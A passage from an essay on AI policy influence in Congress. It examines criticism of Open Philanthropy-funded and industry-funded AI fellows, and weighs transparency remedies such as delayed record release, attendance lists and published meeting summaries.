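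Critics inferred that Open Philanthropy was using the fellows to focus Congress's attention on distant catastrophes rather than existing harms such as biased algorithms. They also feared that licensing rules would protect the largest developers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest.

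Horizon replied that it didn't push a policy agenda or direct its fellows' work in their host offices. Defenders could add that Congress badly needed the help. Akash Wasil had spent part of that spring explaining to aides what a large language model was. If outside groups aren't allowed to pay for experts, offices will depend even more on company lobbyists for information, unless Congress hires experts itself.

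Critics had good evidence that one funder had paid for many of the people advising Congress on AI, but much less evidence that these people had changed any bill. A funder can have influence without giving orders, for example if the programme attracts applicants who already share the funder's worries. But an office that is worried about advanced AI is also more likely to ask for an AI fellow. To separate a fellow's influence from the office's existing views, a researcher would need to compare the bills of offices that got a fellow with those of similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

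The same objection applied to industry. In December 2023 Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed another group of AI fellows in Congress with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Most of those companies stood to gain or lose directly from AI laws. Schmidt's money had raised similar questions at the White House science office. *OSTP*, a page kept by the advocacy group CAIDP, records a request for documents about his role in AI policy there, including messages involving staff who had received funding from his organisation. The group could at least request these documents because the office is subject to FOIA.

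The suspicion behind the 2023 stories persisted two years later. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, and the draft order that leaked that November attributed a similar strategy to supporters of state AI laws. Neither accusation depended on the fellows, and people had already suspected AI safety groups of serving large developers before Politico wrote about Horizon. The reporting gave this suspicion a concrete example, but there is little sign that it decided any of the policy disputes of 2025 and 2026. By June 2026 critics were raising a similar objection to the industry-funded trip that took congressional aides to Austin.

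### Partial remedies

Publishing records after a delay can reveal who wrote a draft without making the first conversations public, but the length of the delay matters. Suppose Congress passes the testing law in 2027 and has to renew it in 2030. If the senator's office releases the drafts and outside comments after two years, the start-up can use them to argue for changes at the renewal. If the office waits five years, as the Federal Reserve does, the records will come out after the renewal and be useful mainly to historians. White House records take even longer, because the public can't request them until five years after a president leaves office. Tying the release date to the next decision would help more than setting a fixed number of years, but outsiders would still get late notice of the original law.

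Attendance lists take little work to produce, and an office can publish them before a meeting as easily as afterwards. If the list for next week's discussion of a testing bill includes four large developers and no small ones, a start-up can ask for an invitation. A list shows who had access but not who had influence, and readers may blame the most famous guest for a clause. At a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, participants would have to agree to the list's publication first, and some might stay away.

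Publishing comments along with the draft can help with both late notice and hidden authorship. American agencies usually have to publish proposed binding rules, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Their responses are similar to what raised acceptance in the school experiments, but people can check the agencies' explanations against the comments. Congress and the president don't have to follow this process when they write bills and executive orders. Europe's expert group on AI also held a public consultation on its draft ethics guidelines.

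In many Federal Communications Commission proceedings, outsiders may meet officials privately but must then file a public summary of what they argued, usually within two business days. A senator could ask her visitors to do the same. The developer's lawyer would write that 30 days was the longest wait his company could accept, and the start-up could answer him before the vote. But the lawyer would choose the wording, and he might make his most awkward argument by phone to keep it out of the summary. Aides could correct a misleading summary, though they would need time and a reason to do so.

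Disclosing funding helps people judge an adviser's interests but doesn't show what the adviser changed. The Horizon case also shows that a disclosure on a funder's website may not reach the people who need it. An office could publish a list of its outside-funded fellows, with each fellow's funder and subjects. It could also keep fellows off bills that would directly benefit their funders. That restriction would be harder to apply to a philanthropic funder with broad views on AI than to a company with a product to sell. Almost any AI bill would matter to the philanthropic funder, so a strict rule would leave its fellows with almost no AI bills to work on.
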